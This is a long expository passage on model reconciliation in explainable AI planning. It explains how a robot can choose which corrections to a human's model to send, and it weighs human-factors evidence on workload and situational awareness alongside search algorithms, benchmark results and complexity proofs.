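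Vannini and colleagues ran a remote desktop instead of sending the map data, so the base received a picture of the robot's screen. The operator could see the map, but without the data, a computer at the base could not have checked whether the robot's route was the best one.

Sending only the changes helps much less with a learned model. If 1% of a billion parameters have changed, each changed parameter takes about 30 bits to identify and 16 bits for its new value, or 460 million bits in total. Sending them takes 46 seconds at 10 Mbit/s and 13 hours at 9,600 bits per second. Retraining can alter every parameter, and then the changes take at least as many bits as the whole model.

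## Estimating what the message costs the person

Ten corrections take a quarter of a second to send as text over the 9,600-bit line. They come to about 300 characters, or 50 words, so an adult reading at an ordinary 240 words a minute needs about 12 seconds to read them. The 181 items in the expanded version of Fetch's difference are longer, at about 40 characters each, and would take nearly five minutes to read. After reading, the commander still has to fit each correction into what they already believe.

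The other two objections to the full difference, higher cognitive load and lower situational awareness, are separate claims, since one is about effort and the other is about knowledge. A commander who studies a long report for a minute may end up tired but very well informed. Chakraborti and colleagues measured neither, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of how much robots and other automated systems show the people supervising them. None of those studies counted model corrections, which limits how far their numbers apply here.

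### Where the load comes from

Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items, and many later estimates are nearer four. Ten separate corrections exceed both figures. But people can group items, so three blocked doors along one corridor may become a single thought, "the east corridor is out". They also don't have to memorise corrections that stay on the screen.

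A person still has to combine the information in a message when the text stays on the screen. Marusich and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Information Availability on Command-and-Control Decision Making*, left every report visible during their experiments and still suspected that participants had reached the limit of how much information they could combine. A commander who wants to check the robot's route has to apply the corrections to the map and then compare the possible routes, which is harder than reading the corrections.

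Sorting the corrections adds more work. Suppose only two of the ten explain the route. A plain list doesn't mark them, so the commander would have to check each item against the route, though with a map they wouldn't need to try all 45 possible pairs. Highlighting those two would spare the commander most of this effort without shortening the message, but the robot would have to run the search that sending everything was meant to avoid.

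The commander also has other work, and may miss a radio call or lose track of a crew while reading. Hospital staff who watch many patients' heart monitors face a similar conflict. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* describes how a nearby emergency can take up all their attention and leave a whole unit effectively unmonitored.

A longer message can also reduce mental load. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions*, a review, notes that long descriptions of a robot's decisions take effort to process, while a robot that gives the cause of a problem on the road saves people from guessing. A commander who can't see why the robot is heading for a dead end is already putting effort into working it out. The net load of an explanation is the effort it takes minus the effort it saves, and the last few items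 on a long list may save very little.

A heavier workload doesn't always hurt performance. According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, a 2026 review, people perform best at moderate workloads and make more errors when they are overloaded or bored. Ten corrections might be welcome during a quiet hour but harmful during an evacuation.

### What a long message does to awareness

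Researchers call Endsley's three levels perception, comprehension and projection, and a long message could help or harm the commander at each.

A crowded screen harms perception because it makes each item easier to miss, and a commander reading the list isn't looking at anything else. But the list may be the only way the commander can learn that rubble has filled a corridor, since nobody outside can see it.

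A person understands less if ten corrections in no particular order remain unconnected facts. But a commander who knows that the bottom passage is open and the usual corridor is blocked can see that the robot is taking the only way through. If the commander knew only that the bottom passage was open, the robot's route would still look like the best one, but the commander wouldn't know it was the only one.

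Projection may suffer if the commander spends too long on the list and falls behind events, particularly if the building is still collapsing. But once the commander has absorbed the full difference, they can predict the robot's later routes as well as understand the current one.

Extra corrections can help the commander even if they have no bearing on the plan being explained. Chakraborti and colleagues objected to including such information, but situational awareness covers everything the commander needs to know for the job, including rubble in a corridor that only a second team would use. Leaving out corrections about the robot's wrist joints, however, would not reduce that awareness. The awareness objection is therefore strong for some full differences and wrong for others of the same length.

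According to the 2026 review of workload, a very high workload can also use up the mental resources that awareness depends on. A message that would raise the commander's awareness when they have attention to spare can therefore lower it when they don't.

### Measuring load and awareness

The most common measure of load is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. Each rating runs from 0 to 100, and the simplest overall score is the average of the six ratings.

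In the weighted version, participants also compare the six scales in pairs and choose which of each pair contributed more to their workload. Six scales make 15 pairs. If *r* is the rating on a scale and *w* is the number of times the person chose that scale, then

workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

People fill in the questionnaire afterwards, so it can't show when the task was hard. They may also interpret its scales in unexpected ways. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an experiment in which extra text raised the total score, mainly because participants rated physical demand higher. The experimenters thought participants might have counted reading as physical work.

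Researchers can measure load less directly by giving participants a secondary task, such as comparing shapes, alongside the main one. If the main task needs more of their attention, participants should become slower or less accurate at the secondary task. Researchers have to score both tasks, because some people will keep doing well on the secondary task by neglecting the main one.

The usual test of awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers freeze the task at a moment the participant can't predict, blank the display and ask what was going on. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, did this just after a remote-controlled car shot out from behind a table. They asked which way the car was moving (perception), whether it was heading for the participant's path (comprehension) and whether it would cross in front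 of the participant or behind (projection). They then compared the answers with what had happened.

SAGAT measures knowledge, whereas a self-rating scale such as the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people how aware they feel. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra information improved SAGAT scores but not SART scores, and suggest that SART may reflect confidence more than awareness. SAGAT's weakness is that its score depends on which questions are asked, so someone has to decide in advance what the person ought to know.

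### One message that raises both

A hypothetical example shows how load and awareness can rise together. A commander is about to send a second team down the north corridor, which is full of rubble. The robot can send only the two corrections that explain its own route, or all ten, including one about the rubble. If the commander needs 4 seconds to read each correction and find it on the map, the short message takes 8 seconds and the long one takes 40. Twenty seconds after the message arrives, a firefighter radios that their air is running low, and a commander who is still reading misses the call. A minute later, a researcher freezes the exercise and asks four questions.

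| Question | Level | After two corrections | After ten corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the north corridor clear? | Perception | Wrong | Right |
| Can the second team reach the stairs that way? | Comprehension | Wrong | Right |
| Where will the team have to stop if it leaves now? | Projection | Wrong | Right |
| Which firefighter is low on air? | Perception | Right | Wrong |

The long message takes five times as long to absorb and raises the awareness score from one in four to three in four. If a researcher had asked three questions about the crew and one about the building, the long message would have lowered the score. Neither score would show which commander did better, since a missed call about air could kill someone.

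### Robots in simulated searches

In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) added information to a robot operator's screen. They recruited 16 university staff and students for a mock disaster search outdoors and analysed the results of 14. Each person did two five-minute searches, one with the usual map, camera and sensor readings and one that added three scores, from 0 to 1, for signs of human activity, radiation and noise in the robot's laser scanner. The robot could follow a set route by itself, or the operator could take over. During the searches, the operator also had to judge whether pairs of 3D objects were identical or mirror images.

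With the scores on the screen, NASA-TLX ratings fell (*p* = 0.007, *r* = 0.72). Operators also switched between manual and automatic control sooner when conditions changed (*p* = 0.04, *r* = 0.57). The researchers counted an effect size (*r*) above 0.5 as strong. The scores made no significant difference to how many victims operators found or how well they compared the objects. If the scores had freed a lot of attention, operators might have compared the objects better, but a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group of 14.

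Ruan and colleagues tested 12 measures without adjusting for the number of tests, because they regarded the study as exploratory. The strictest common adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, would have required a *p*-value below about 0.004, which none of the results reached. Participants reported more trust in their awareness with the scores, but the study never froze the task to test whether they knew more.

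The scores are more like a summary than a long list, since each condenses sensor data into a single number, and the ordinary screen already showed the radiation readings. The system also sounded a warning whenever a score rose, which alone could explain the faster switching. The experiment suggests that a little well-chosen interpretation can lower perceived load, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of eight additional corrections.

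Qu and colleagues varied only how information was displayed. Thirty people worked with a robot dog in a cluttered room that stood in for a collapsed building. The dog scanned for places that needed attention, and the participants walked to each one and solved a word puzzle there. Half saw the dog's position and planned path on a phone. The other half wore augmented-reality glasses, which drew the same information over the room and added a small map. Each participant answered 18 SAGAT questions over three freezes, nine about the robot and nine about the surroundings.

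The glasses helped people perceive the robot. At the first freeze, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where it was relative to them, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. The glasses didn't improve comprehension or projection, and they made no significant difference to any question about the surroundings. Mental demand averaged 58.0 with glasses and 60.3 with phones, and none of the six NASA-TLX scales differed significantly. With 15 people in each group, the study could have missed modest differences.

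Eye tracking showed that people with glasses spent less time looking at the map but gave much of that time to the virtual markings instead of the room, which may explain why the benefit was so narrow. A robot could likewise draw its corrections on the commander's map instead of listing them. On this evidence, the commander might find a blocked corridor faster but understand no better what it meant for the crews.

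The choice between speech and a screen also affects how much effort a message takes to follow. In a simulated hospital, *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (2025) found that teams reported less mental demand and effort with a robot that communicated verbally than with one that used non-verbal cues. This result may not apply to a commander who is already listening to several radio channels.

### The case for telling people more

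Much of the older evidence comes from research on agent transparency, which means showing people what an automated system is doing and why. A widely used model from 2014 has three levels that roughly follow Endsley's. At the first level the system shows its goals, at the second it adds its reasons, and at the third it adds the outcomes it expects.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested three amounts of detail. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles while a program recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants judged the recommendations more accurately when they had more detail, without deciding more slowly or perceiving a higher workload.

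The 2024 paper reports a larger experiment of the same kind. In it, 131 students each completed 100 missions with a sparse display and 100 with a fuller one, using a recommender that was right 75% of the time. The fuller display showed which conditions the recommender had taken into account, such as rain, and how they would affect each vehicle. With it, students made faster, more accurate decisions and reported a lower workload. Some students also saw whether the recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They rejected advice more often when confidence was low, but seeing this information did not improve any measure overall.

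Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 transparency experiments published up to January 2021. Nine measured situational awareness, and transparency either improved it or had no effect in each. Only two experiments found that transparency increased workload, and several found that it reduced workload. This is the best evidence that telling people more does not necessarily overload them.

Whether extra information helped depended on its content. In one experiment, nuclear control-room operators reported better awareness when they got information from the automation about what had failed and why. In another, information about only what had failed didn't improve operators' reported awareness. More displays sometimes distracted operators from the plant itself. Operators noticed fewer deviations in the process when separate screens showed the activities of automation that ran the whole plant.

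The review is limited because 12 of its 17 experiments used people with no expertise in the job, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The benefits for performance are also less certain than those for awareness. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* pooled ten studies and found no conclusive evidence that transparency improves task performance on average. The 2024 paper cites earlier experiments in which greater transparency made participants more inclined to accept the system's advice, and in one they became worse at rejecting bad advice. A commander who receives a long, detailed message from a mistaken robot might make the same error.

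These transparency experiments mostly added reasons for the decision the person was making. A short explanation of a robot's plan also gives reasons, so the findings support sending it. The remaining items in a full difference don't affect whether the plan is best, and the experiments rarely tested information of that kind. They show that people can handle more detail about a decision they have to make, but not how they would handle eight facts about other parts of the building.

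### The case for telling people less

Marusich and colleagues varied the amount of information more directly. In their first experiment, 24 employees of the US Army Research Laboratory moved units around a grid to capture hidden targets. They received one, five or nine reports about each target. Every report had a 50% chance of being right and was otherwise one square off, so someone who combined several could often work out the exact location.

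Participants took an average of 19.1 seconds to capture a target with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine. The difference wasn't significant, and the number of reports accounted for only about 2% of the variation in their times (η² = 0.02). A program that combined the reports perfectly became much faster when it had more of them, so the extra reports contained useful information. Participants didn't benefit from that information, although it didn't clearly slow them down either.

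In the second experiment, 28 pairs of students split the work, with one student interpreting the reports and the other moving the units. In some pairs, each student saw only the information their own role required, while in others each could also see the partner's information. Pairs with the extra information captured targets no faster, rated their awareness lower (3.04 out of 4 compared with 3.32; *p* = 0.006, η² = 0.08), and trusted their partners less.

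This experiment comes closest of all to sending a full difference, because the extra information concerned the shared mission but wasn't essential to the person's own part in it. However, the participants rated their own awareness, so the lower ratings from those who saw more may mean that they knew less, or only that they were more conscious of how much was going on. Pausing the task to test what they knew could have shown which explanation was right.

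A newer study appears to make the strongest case against extra information. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 US Army aviators carry out four tasks at once in a simple flight simulation, where automation could take over some of the tasks. In half the sessions, an additional panel showed the system's estimate of the pilot's workload and the thresholds at which it would switch the automation on or off. In their summary, the researchers report that the panel increased workload and reduced comprehension and projection, and they recommend hiding it by default.

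The averages suggest a different conclusion. The table below combines the sessions in which the automation took over by itself with those in which it only suggested taking over. The *p*-values are those the study reported, adjusted for multiple tests.

| Measure | Without panel | With panel | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX, 0 to 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 0.765 |
| Workload rated during the task, 1 to 10 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 0.563 |
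| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | below 0.001 |
| Score for monitoring warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 | 0.001 |
| SAGAT perception, 0 to 1 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.198 |
| SAGAT comprehension, 0 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.006 |
| SAGAT projection, 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 | below 0.001 |

Pilots rated their workload about the same with and without the panel. Vogl and colleagues based their claim of higher workload on a combined analysis of ten measures. Only two of these, multitasking efficiency and light monitoring, differed reliably when tested separately, and both were better with the panel. Comprehension fell, as the summary says, but projection more than doubled. The discussion repeats the summary's version throughout, so the columns or signs in the results may contain an error. Until the researchers resolve the contradiction, the study can't count as evidence that extra information overloads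 pilots.

If the averages are right, one panel helped pilots anticipate events but made the current situation harder to understand, and a single awareness score would have hidden both effects. Besides displaying information, the panel let pilots adjust how the automation made its decisions.

### Away from the pressure of the task

People can also receive extra information when they have nothing else to do. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), 66 people supervised two simulated vehicles, reviewed their performance and then tried again on a new map. Some reviewed a replay that highlighted hazards and showed when each vehicle was driving itself. Others watched an ordinary recording or only listened to the experimenter. All three groups performed better the second time, with no significant difference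 between them. The detailed replay improved awareness most among people who started with low SAGAT scores. Extra detail may therefore help the people who know least, even if it doesn't make the team faster.

Better awareness doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. A commander could learn about every blocked corridor and still give the same orders.

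Most of these experiments took place on a computer or in a mock-up, and their workload measurements may not carry over to a real emergency. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) had 28 people guard computer servers with the help of patrol robots. Half did this in real campus buildings and half in a simulation with the same floor plans, robot routes and walking speeds. NASA-TLX workload still differed significantly between the two groups, and interviews showed that they also used different strategies and thought about the robots differently.

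## Finding the shortest message that still works

A robot that sends less than the full difference must decide which corrections matter, and a wrong choice can leave the person more confused than before. Chakraborti and colleagues wanted the robot to leave out whatever has no bearing on its plan. They defined several kinds of short explanation for this purpose but did not formally define "relevant".

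### When a difference is relevant

A difference *d* between two models is relevant to a plan if it can change whether the plan is optimal. The test compares the models M_H + E and M_H + E + *d*, where E is a set of other corrections that the person might already have made. If, for at least one choice of E, the robot's plan is optimal in one of these models but not in the other, then *d* is relevant; otherwise it is irrelevant.

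In the damaged building, the open passage at the bottom of the map is relevant because the robot's route is impossible on the commander's map without it and optimal with it. The test classes the rubble in the usual corridor as irrelevant, though it might matter to a second team, because knowing about it doesn't change how the commander judges the route. If the commander thinks the bottom passage is blocked, the route looks impossible whether or not they know about the rubble, and once they know the passage is open, the route is the best one either way.

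A shortest explanation never contains an irrelevant correction, since the robot could drop it and the plan would stay optimal. But it can leave out relevant ones. All three of Fetch's differences pass the test for relevance, as the table of messages below shows, yet one of them is enough to explain the plan. For Fetch, the complaint about the full difference should therefore be that some of the detail is unnecessary, not that it is irrelevant.

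### Correcting only the actions in the plan

One way to shorten the message is to send only the differences in the costs, preconditions and effects of the actions that appear in the plan. Chakraborti and colleagues called this a plan patch explanation (PPE). Like sending every difference, this requires no search.

A PPE can be too long and incomplete at the same time. Suppose the flatmate watching the shopper wrongly believes that the park gate is open and that the walk by the road takes 20 minutes. The plan consists of walking by the road and buying milk, so the PPE contains two items, one to remove the walk's duration of 20 minutes and one to add the correct duration of 15. The flatmate then knows that the shopper's plan takes 17 minutes, but still believes that a 12-minute plan through the park would work.

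Telling the flatmate about the locked gate would have been enough. The flatmate would still overestimate the time by the road, but would see no faster way to get milk. The PPE omits the gate because the gate affects only an action that the plan doesn't use. Chakraborti and colleagues note that VAL, a program that checks plans by simulating them, would have the same weakness if someone extended it to compare two models.

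For Fetch, the PPE is identical to the full difference, because all three differences concern moving or tucking and the plan includes both actions.

### Eight possible messages for Fetch

Fetch has three corrections that it could send:

- the tucked-arm rule: moving requires a tucked arm
- the crouching rule: moving requires the robot to be crouched
- the tucking effect: tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch

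Each correction is either in the message or not, so there are eight possible messages. The table gives the result of each one when every action costs 1. The robot's plan has four steps: pick up the block, tuck, move, and put the block down.

| Corrections sent | Shortest plan in the human's model | Robot's plan in that model | Complete? | Still complete after any further correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
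| None | 3 steps, with no tuck or crouch | One step too long | No | – |
| Tucked-arm rule | 4 steps, with a tuck | Optimal | Yes | No |
| Crouching rule | 4 steps, with a crouch | Impossible | No | – |
| Tucking effect | 3 steps, with no tuck or crouch | One step too long | No | – |
| Tucked-arm rule and crouching rule | 5 steps, with a tuck and a crouch | Impossible | No | – |
| Tucked-arm rule and tucking effect | 4 steps, with a tuck | Optimal | Yes | Yes |
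| Crouching rule and tucking effect | 4 steps, with a tuck or a crouch | Optimal, but tied | Yes | Yes |
| All three | 4 steps, with a tuck | Optimal | Yes | Yes |

Four of the eight messages are complete. The shortest contains only the tucked-arm rule. It is the minimally complete explanation (MCE), meaning a complete explanation with the fewest corrections.

If the person later learns the crouching rule, which is also true, this explanation no longer makes sense of the plan. They now think Fetch must both tuck and crouch, but they see it only tuck. Sreedharan and colleagues compare explanations of this kind to high-school physics, where students learn Newton's laws first and relativity later.

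A minimally monotonic explanation (MME) avoids the problem. It is the smallest set E for which the plan is optimal in M_H + E′ for every set E′ that contains E and consists only of true corrections. Fetch has two MMEs, each with two corrections. One combines the tucked-arm rule with the tucking effect, and the other combines the crouching rule with the tucking effect. Chakraborti and colleagues give only the second as their example. (They print its crouching rule for the move from location 2 to location 1, presumably by mistake, since the plan goes the other way.)

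The two MMEs are equally good by definition, but they leave the person with different beliefs. Someone who learns the crouching rule and the tucking effect thinks that crouching alone is enough, so they may try to drive the robot with its arm out. They may also ask why Fetch tucked when it could have crouched, because a complete explanation allows another plan to tie with the robot's. If tucking cost more than crouching, the plans would no longer tie and this message would not be complete. The message with the tucked-arm rule avoids both problems and contains the MCE. The other message doesn't contain it, which shows that an MCE need not be part of a given MME, although it can never be longer than one.

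The table also shows that a single true correction can make a plan look worse. Sent alone, the crouching rule makes a plan that seemed to waste a step seem impossible. It doesn't meet even the 2017 paper's broadest definition of an explanation, which includes any set of corrections that brings the plan's cost closer to the best available cost.

The robot therefore can't judge a partial message by how many errors it corrects. Fetch can send its three corrections one at a time in six different orders, and in only one order does the plan become optimal after the first correction and stay optimal. In that order, Fetch sends the tucked-arm rule first, then the tucking effect, then the crouching rule.

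### Searching forwards from the human's model

To find an MCE, Chakraborti and colleagues search through partly corrected versions of the human's model. They use A\*, a standard method that always continues from the most promising option found so far. Here, the search favors versions with fewer corrections.

1. The program puts the uncorrected human's model in a queue.
2. It takes out a model with the fewest corrections.
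3. It runs a planner on that model to find the cost of an optimal plan.
4. If the robot's plan has the same cost in that model, the program stops and returns the corrections that produced it.
5. If not, the program creates every model that has one more correction, skips any that it has already examined, and adds the rest to the queue.
6. It returns to step 2.

The program tries every message with one correction before any message with two, so the first explanation it finds is a shortest one. For Fetch, it starts with the uncorrected model, where the plan is one step too long, then tries single corrections until it reaches the tucked-arm rule. It therefore runs the planner between two and four times.

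*n* differences produce 2ⁿ possible messages, or 1,024 for ten differences. The program seldom has to try them all, and the number it tries can depend more on the length of the shortest explanation than on the number of differences. With ten differences, it examines at most 56 messages (1 + 10 + 45) if the shortest explanation has two corrections, and at most 176 if it has three.

Chakraborti and colleagues add a rule for choosing among messages of equal length. The program first tries corrections that affect either the robot's plan or the competing plan, which is the best plan in the model it is examining. If a correction affects neither, the competing plan remains valid and better than the robot's, so the correction cannot complete the explanation by itself. Including the competing plan lets the search find the locked gate that a PPE misses.

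The planner has to check that the robot's plan is optimal in the person's corrected model, even when the person's only complaint is that the plan is impossible. A correction that makes the plan possible may not be enough, because another mistake in the person's model can then make a different plan look better.

### Searching backwards from the robot's model

An MME has to stay complete through every possible later correction, so the program searches backward from the robot's model, where the plan is certainly optimal. It puts the person's mistakes back one at a time to find the largest group the person can keep without ever doubting the plan. The robot then sends corrections for the remaining mistakes.

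For Fetch, the program starts with all three corrections. It can remove either the tucked-arm rule or the crouching rule and the plan remains optimal. Removing the tucking effect makes the plan impossible, so the program records that the person must have this correction. It then tries removing both rules, which makes the plan one step too long. The person therefore needs the tucking effect and one of the two rules, which gives the two MMEs in the table.

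Once a group of mistakes spoils the plan, the program skips every larger group that contains it. An MME can't leave a larger group uncorrected, because the person might correct some of those mistakes and be left with only the group that spoils the plan. With this rule, the program examines five of Fetch's eight models.

Chakraborti and colleagues counted the models their program expanded (used to generate further ones) in four BlocksWorld problems, which involve stacking blocks. Each problem had ten differences, giving 1,024 possible models, of which the program expanded 128, 64, 32 and 32. The reported MMEs had three, four, five and five corrections. The counts match 2 raised to the number of differences the MME leaves out, such as 2⁷ = 128 when it leaves out seven. So the backward search is slowest when the most differences can be left out, which is also when shortening the explanation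 is most useful.

### A cheaper test that can miss alternatives

Most of the computing time goes into running the planner to check whether the plan is optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore tried an approximate search that replaces this check with three quicker ones:

- The robot's plan must work in the corrected model.
- Either the plan must cost less than it did in the original human's model, or the plan that the person expected must no longer work.
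- Every action in the plan must achieve something that a later action or the goal needs, and no action in between may undo it.

Fetch's tucked-arm rule passes all three checks. With the rule added, Fetch's plan works, the expected three-step plan fails, and tucking the arm serves a purpose. No other single correction passes, so the approximate search finds the right answer without computing an optimal plan for each candidate.

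In exchange, the approximate search no longer guarantees completeness, because it may rule out only one competing plan. Suppose the flatmate also believes, wrongly, that the shopper could get the milk by bus in 14 minutes. The news about the gate passes all three checks, but the flatmate still thinks the bus is faster than the road.

### What the benchmarks showed

The 2017 paper tested these methods on 12 problems, four from each of three domains that planning researchers often use: BlocksWorld, Rover (gathering data with a planetary rover), and Logistics (delivering packages). To create each human's model, Chakraborti and colleagues randomly removed preconditions and effects from the robot's actions. The MCE times below are for the search that uses the rule about competing plans.

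| Domain | Full difference | PPE | MME | MCE | Seconds to find an MCE | Seconds to find an MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 4 to 8 | 3 to 5 | 2 or 3 | 12 to 127 | 305 to 1,101 |
| Rover | 10 | 9 or 10 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 13 to 105 | 2,018 to 3,801 |
| Logistics | 5 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 71 to 100 | 9 to 14 |

How much the MCE shortened the explanation depended heavily on the domain. In one Rover problem with ten differences between the models, the MCE contained one correction and the PPE contained nine. In two of the Logistics problems, the MCE had to include all five differences. Chakraborti and colleagues observe that in most of the Logistics problems, putting back a single mistake was enough to spoil the plan. This is probably because the domain has few kinds of action and a delivery uses most of them.

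Chakraborti and colleagues wrote that both MCEs and MMEs were about 20% of the size of the full difference "in certain domains". For MCEs, that is about right in BlocksWorld (25%) and Rover (17.5%), but not in Logistics (90%). For MMEs, it is about right only in Rover, since those in BlocksWorld averaged 42.5%. Across all 12 problems, the MCEs contained 35 of the 100 differences and the MMEs contained 42.

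The MCE and MME were the same length in eight of the 12 problems, including every Rover and Logistics problem. Their "rule of thumb" that the MCE is strictly shorter than the MME, and the MME far shorter than the full difference, therefore also overstates the pattern. When the lengths are equal, a robot that sends the MME gains protection against later corrections without sending a longer message, although finding the MME can take far more computing. In three of the four Rover problems, finding the MME took about 20 times as long as finding the MCE, and in the fourth it took almost 300 times as long.

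The rule about competing plans reduced the search time in all four BlocksWorld problems, in one case from 34.7 seconds to 11.7, but made little difference elsewhere. In ten problems, the approximate search returned a message as long as the MCE and saved at most 14% of the time. In the other two, both from Logistics, it cut the time from about 100 seconds to 36 but returned only three corrections. The shortest complete explanation had five, so these messages must have been incomplete.

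A second test used newly generated versions of the human's model to increase the number of differences from the robot's model in four BlocksWorld problems. The table gives the time in seconds to find an exact MCE.

| Differences | Possible messages | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2.2 | 18.2 | 4.7 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 6.0 | 109.4 | 15.4 | 110.2 |
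| 7 | 128 | 7.3 | 600.1 | 23.3 | 606.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 48.4 | 6,849.9 | 264.2 | 6,803.6 |

In the second problem, the search time rose from 18.2 seconds to 6,849.9 seconds, or almost two hours. Each additional difference multiplied it by about 2.3. In the first problem, the search still took less than a minute with ten differences, so the number of differences is a poor predictor of search time.

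These searches take a long time compared with the effort they are meant to save. A person can read ten corrections in about 12 seconds, though working out what they mean for the plan takes longer. A commander who waits 100 seconds for a two-line answer might have preferred the ten lines immediately. The wait would matter less if the robot searched before anyone asked, but in a collapsing building the answer could be out of date by the time someone did.

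The benchmarks are less informative about real misunderstandings, because people's mistakes are unlikely to be random deletions from a robot's model. Every correction in these tests also added something the person was missing, so the tests didn't cover cases where the person has to drop a false belief, such as the belief that the gate is open.

### Why the problem is hard

To study how hard the problem is in general, Sreedharan and colleagues asked in their 2022 paper whether there is a complete explanation with exactly *k* corrections. For Fetch, the answer is no when *k* is 0 and yes when it is 1, 2 or 3. A program can find the shortest explanation by testing 0, 1, 2 and so on until the answer is yes.

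They proved that this question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete (read "sigma-two-p complete"). A problem is in the better-known class NP if anyone can quickly check a proposed solution. In Σ₂ᵖ, a solution must withstand every possible challenge, although checking any single challenge is quick. Here the solution is a set of corrections and the challenges are shorter plans. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in its class.

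The proof has two halves. To show that the question is no harder than the class allows, Sreedharan and colleagues translate it into a logical formula of the form

∃*X*, *Z* ∀*Y*: φ₁(*X*) ∧ ¬φ₂(*X*, *Y*) ∧ φ₃(*X*, *Z*).

The variables *X* describe the corrections, *Z* describes how the robot's plan unfolds, and *Y* describes a possible shorter plan. The part φ₁ limits the number of corrections to *k*, φ₃ is true if the robot's plan works after those corrections, and φ₂ is true if the shorter plan works. The whole formula is true if some choice of corrections makes the robot's plan work and every shorter plan fail.

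The other half shows that the question is at least as hard as any other in the class. It builds two planning models from any formula of the form ∃*X* ∀*Y* φ. The explanation sets the values of *X* by changing the starting state. A shorter plan can reach the goal only by setting *Y* to values that make φ false, so the robot's longer plan is optimal only if no such values exist. A program that finds explanations could therefore also decide whether the formula is true.

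The MCE search may have to check whether a plan is optimal in many models, and even one such check is hard. Sreedharan and Bercher cite a 2024 proof that verifying whether a given plan is optimal is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

Finding an explanation is probably easier than planning with no limit on the plan's length, which is PSPACE-complete, because PSPACE contains all of Σ₂ᵖ. It is probably harder than finding a plan no longer than a given one, which is NP-complete. Both comparisons assume that these complexity classes differ, which is widely believed but unproved. These results describe the worst case, so a particular robot's problems may still be quick to solve. But no algorithm can always find the shortest explanation in polynomial time unless P = NP.

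### Learning from failed messages

*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* uses the failure of one candidate message to choose the next. Its program converts the robot's and the person's models into logical statements and requires that the person be able to prove that no shorter plan exists.

In everyday terms, the paper's small example might go like this. A robot wants to convince someone that it took the lift. It knows that it took either the lift or the stairs. It knows that anything on the stairs appears on a camera, and that the camera recorded nothing. It also knows that anything on the stairs triggers a sensor, and that the sensor stayed silent. The person knows only that the camera recorded nothing.

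The program first tries sending nothing, which fails. A logic solver finds that every adequate message must include either the camera rule or the sensor rule. The program then tries the camera rule alone, which also fails. This failure shows that every adequate message must also mention that the robot took the lift or the stairs. The program next tries the smallest hitting set, which is the smallest message that includes at least one member of every required group. This message works, and the program has tried three of the 16 possible messages.

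The paper compares this method with the 2017 search on 12 problems from the same three domains. When the human's model lacked several preconditions and effects for each action, the 2017 search finished none of the problems within 1,500 seconds, while the hitting-set method solved each in 0.2 to 136.5 seconds. When all the preconditions were missing, the time for one Logistics problem fell from 271 seconds to 0.2. The new method wasn't always faster. On one BlocksWorld problem where the human's model had fewer gaps, it took 125 seconds, compared with 9.5 for the older search.

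Sreedharan and colleagues argued in 2022 that the method solves a slightly different problem. It adds missing statements but removes a false belief only if that belief contradicts the robot's knowledge, so it may leave in place a belief in a shortcut that does not exist. It also makes the plan possible first and proves it optimal afterwards, which can make the message longer than necessary.

Suppose a robot plans to collect a parcel at a front desk, pass through a security door and climb several flights of stairs. The person thinks that the door requires a badge and that the robot has none. Either of two corrections would show the person that the plan is possible: the door doesn't require a badge, or the desk issues one. But the person also believes that a badge is enough to use the express lift, which in fact requires a key as well. If the robot says that the desk issues a badge, the person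 will think the lift is a faster route, and the robot will have to correct that belief too. If the robot corrects the belief about the door instead, it doesn't need to explain anything else. A program that chooses how to make the plan possible before considering optimality can't determine which correction will lead to the shorter explanation.

### Newer methods

Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) convert the search for an explanation into problems that existing planners can solve. Their more successful version is a Stackelberg problem, in which a leader acts first and a follower then tries to reach a goal. The leader picks up to *k* corrections and carries out the robot's plan in the corrected model. The follower wins by showing either that the plan failed or that a shorter one works. In the Fetch example, if the leader picks the tucked-arm rule, the follower can't deliver the block within three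 steps, so the explanation is complete. If the leader picks the crouching rule, the follower wins because the robot's own plan fails.

In the other version, the planner has to find a set of corrections that works for every outcome of a series of unpredictable actions. Together, those actions cover every sequence shorter than the robot's plan. This is fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning.

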